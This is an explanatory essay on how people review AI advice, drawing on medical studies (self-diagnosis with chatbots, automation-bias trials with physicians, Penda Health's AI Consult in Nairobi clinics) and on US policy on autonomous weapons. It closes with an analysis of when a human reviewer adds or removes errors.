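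When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but they did so in only about 69% of conversations with users, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with incomplete information, and only seven of them supplied more later. Users then left about half of the models' relevant suggestions out of their final answers.

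Participants were also poor at separating good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions that participants listed in their answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%. The models' inconsistency made this harder. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

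The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now out of date. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher exam score doesn't show that they do. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Simulated patients didn't predict the participants' results well either. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did badly on different scenarios from people. The participants were not ill, so real patients might take more care, or be too frightened to describe their symptoms clearly.

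### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

Medical training should make a reviewer better at spotting bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

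Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group was right in about 62% of those cases despite the wrong advice.

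Automation bias probably explains only part of the gap attributed to it in the trial, because the comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its score. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the gap came from incorrect advice lowering scores and how much from correct advice raising them.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the recommendation's likely accuracy, averaged across three models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval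 1.4 to 13.9).

A signal of which answers to doubt therefore seems to help, though the trial can't separate its effect from that of the benchmark figure. The signal may also work less well in practice, because other models can probably recognise an error a researcher has planted more easily than one they would make themselves. In both trials half the flawed group's recommendations were wrong, so neither shows how physicians behave after weeks of nearly perfect advice.

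### Penda Health: the clinician decides first

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship treat most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool in those clinics that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' decisions.

The clinician enters the patient's history, tests, diagnosis or treatment in the electronic record. When the clinician moves to another field, the model reviews the record so far and returns one of three signals. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can keep the original decision.

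Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. The study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions for March and April 2025.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
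| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Installing the software alone did not produce these results. At first, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose warnings were hidden. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group.

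Too many warnings can also make people ignore them. Early versions of Penda's tool showed a red warning whenever part of the history was missing, so Penda relaxed the threshold. When warnings appeared only once the patient left for the pharmacy, clinicians had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change their minds.

The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits even when the tool's last rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% when it was red. These rates are uncertain because the physicians agreed only slightly to moderately better than chance on what counted as an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29).

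The benefit to patients is also unproven. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the visits. These physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

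### Who judges first, and when the model interrupts

The wrong-advice trials and the Penda study used the model in different ways.

| | Wrong-advice trials | Penda Health |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the answer | Model, though the physician need not look | Clinician |
| When the model's advice appears | In every case | When it finds a possible problem |
| If the model misses something | The physician may miss it too | The clinician's own decision stands |
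| If the model is wrong | Its answer may replace a correct one | A false warning may do the same |

A person who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's can compare the two, while a person who reads the model's first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Interrupting reviewers only when there is a problem also saves their attention for the cases that need it. These differences may explain Penda's better result, but neither study compared the two arrangements directly. Penda's clinicians were also treating real patients, and nobody had planted errors in the advice.

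Penda's arrangement adds to the clinician's work, because they do everything they usually would and then read the warnings as well. It therefore can't replace a tool meant to save writing time. As a compromise for discharge summaries, the doctor could enter the allergies, new drugs and stopped drugs before seeing the model's draft. Software could then highlight any differences between the doctor's entries and the draft.

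### What US policy asks of people who use weapons

The US military's main rule on human judgement over weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats defended its vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgement depends on the situation.

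The Directive's design and testing rules require weapons to work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

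Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission or expected enemy requires a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks.

These rules give people the means to intervene, but the Directive doesn't specify how many wrong targets an operator should catch. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover a language model that only recommends targets to a staff officer. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should also count as a weapon system.

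The Directive's wording may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the department warning against a rushed revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft defence bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgement, which is stricter than requiring it to design weapons that allow such judgement.

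### Automation bias in military decisions

The recent debate about automation bias in the US military has relied more on testimony than on experiments like those with physicians. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

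Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour to one officer. The officer has a minute for each, which is enough to compare the coordinates with a list of protected sites but not to obtain a new photograph. If the list and the software rely on the same outdated database, the officer will check every target and still miss a building that has since become a school.

People also make such mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software comparing the sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction. That would be similar to Penda's arrangement, in which a person decides and software flags possible problems.

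An army could get better evidence by borrowing from physician trials. It could give officers planning exercises in which some of the model's recommendations are deliberately wrong, then measure how many they reject under different time limits. For comparison, it would also need to test officers without the model and the model alone. The aim, as with the Defense Innovation Unit's Mystic Depot, is a team of humans and models that does better than either alone.

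The medical studies rarely meet that standard. In the public study, people with a model did worse than the model alone, as did the physicians in NOHARM's study. Penda's clinicians did better with the tool than without it, but the study didn't test the model treating patients by itself.

### Should the reviewer go if the model scores higher alone?

A reviewer can make results worse by overruling correct answers. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The error rate after review is

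e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a model's wrong answers but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Review would then cut an error rate of 10% to 6.8%, but raise an error rate of 1% to about 2.5%. It adds more errors than it removes when the model's own error rate is below about 4%.

The strongest case for removing the reviewer is that the model may do better alone, and there is some evidence for this. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. They also cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better on diagnosis problems than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

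One argument for keeping a human reviewer is that somebody has to be accountable. The department's principles for AI keep its personnel responsible for how they use it, and Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision to fire had been his. But a reviewer with one minute per case may take the blame for mistakes that nobody could have found in that time. An organisation could instead hold a named official responsible for deciding to use the model without review, and for the test evidence behind that decision.

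The other reply is that a model's higher average score on a test may not hold in unfamiliar cases, such as a new disease or an enemy who sets out to deceive it. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that a soldier would judge the child's intent, while software can only match patterns.

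Ramos expects this limit to remain however much data the software has, but no test has settled that. The point about deception is more convincing, since an enemy can stage the very pattern the software has learned to treat as harmless. People also make mistakes in such situations, as Ramos's own account shows. A reviewer adds most when they have information the model lacks, such as from a phone call to the patient or a report from someone who can see the road.

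The choice can differ by task. A clinic could send routine appointment letters without review and check a random sample each week, because it can correct a wrong date with a phone call. It has much more reason to keep a clinician in charge of chest pain, even if the model scores better on average, until tests on its own patients show that the clinician's changes do more harm than good. Nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building, so an army would need far stronger evidence before removing the officer.
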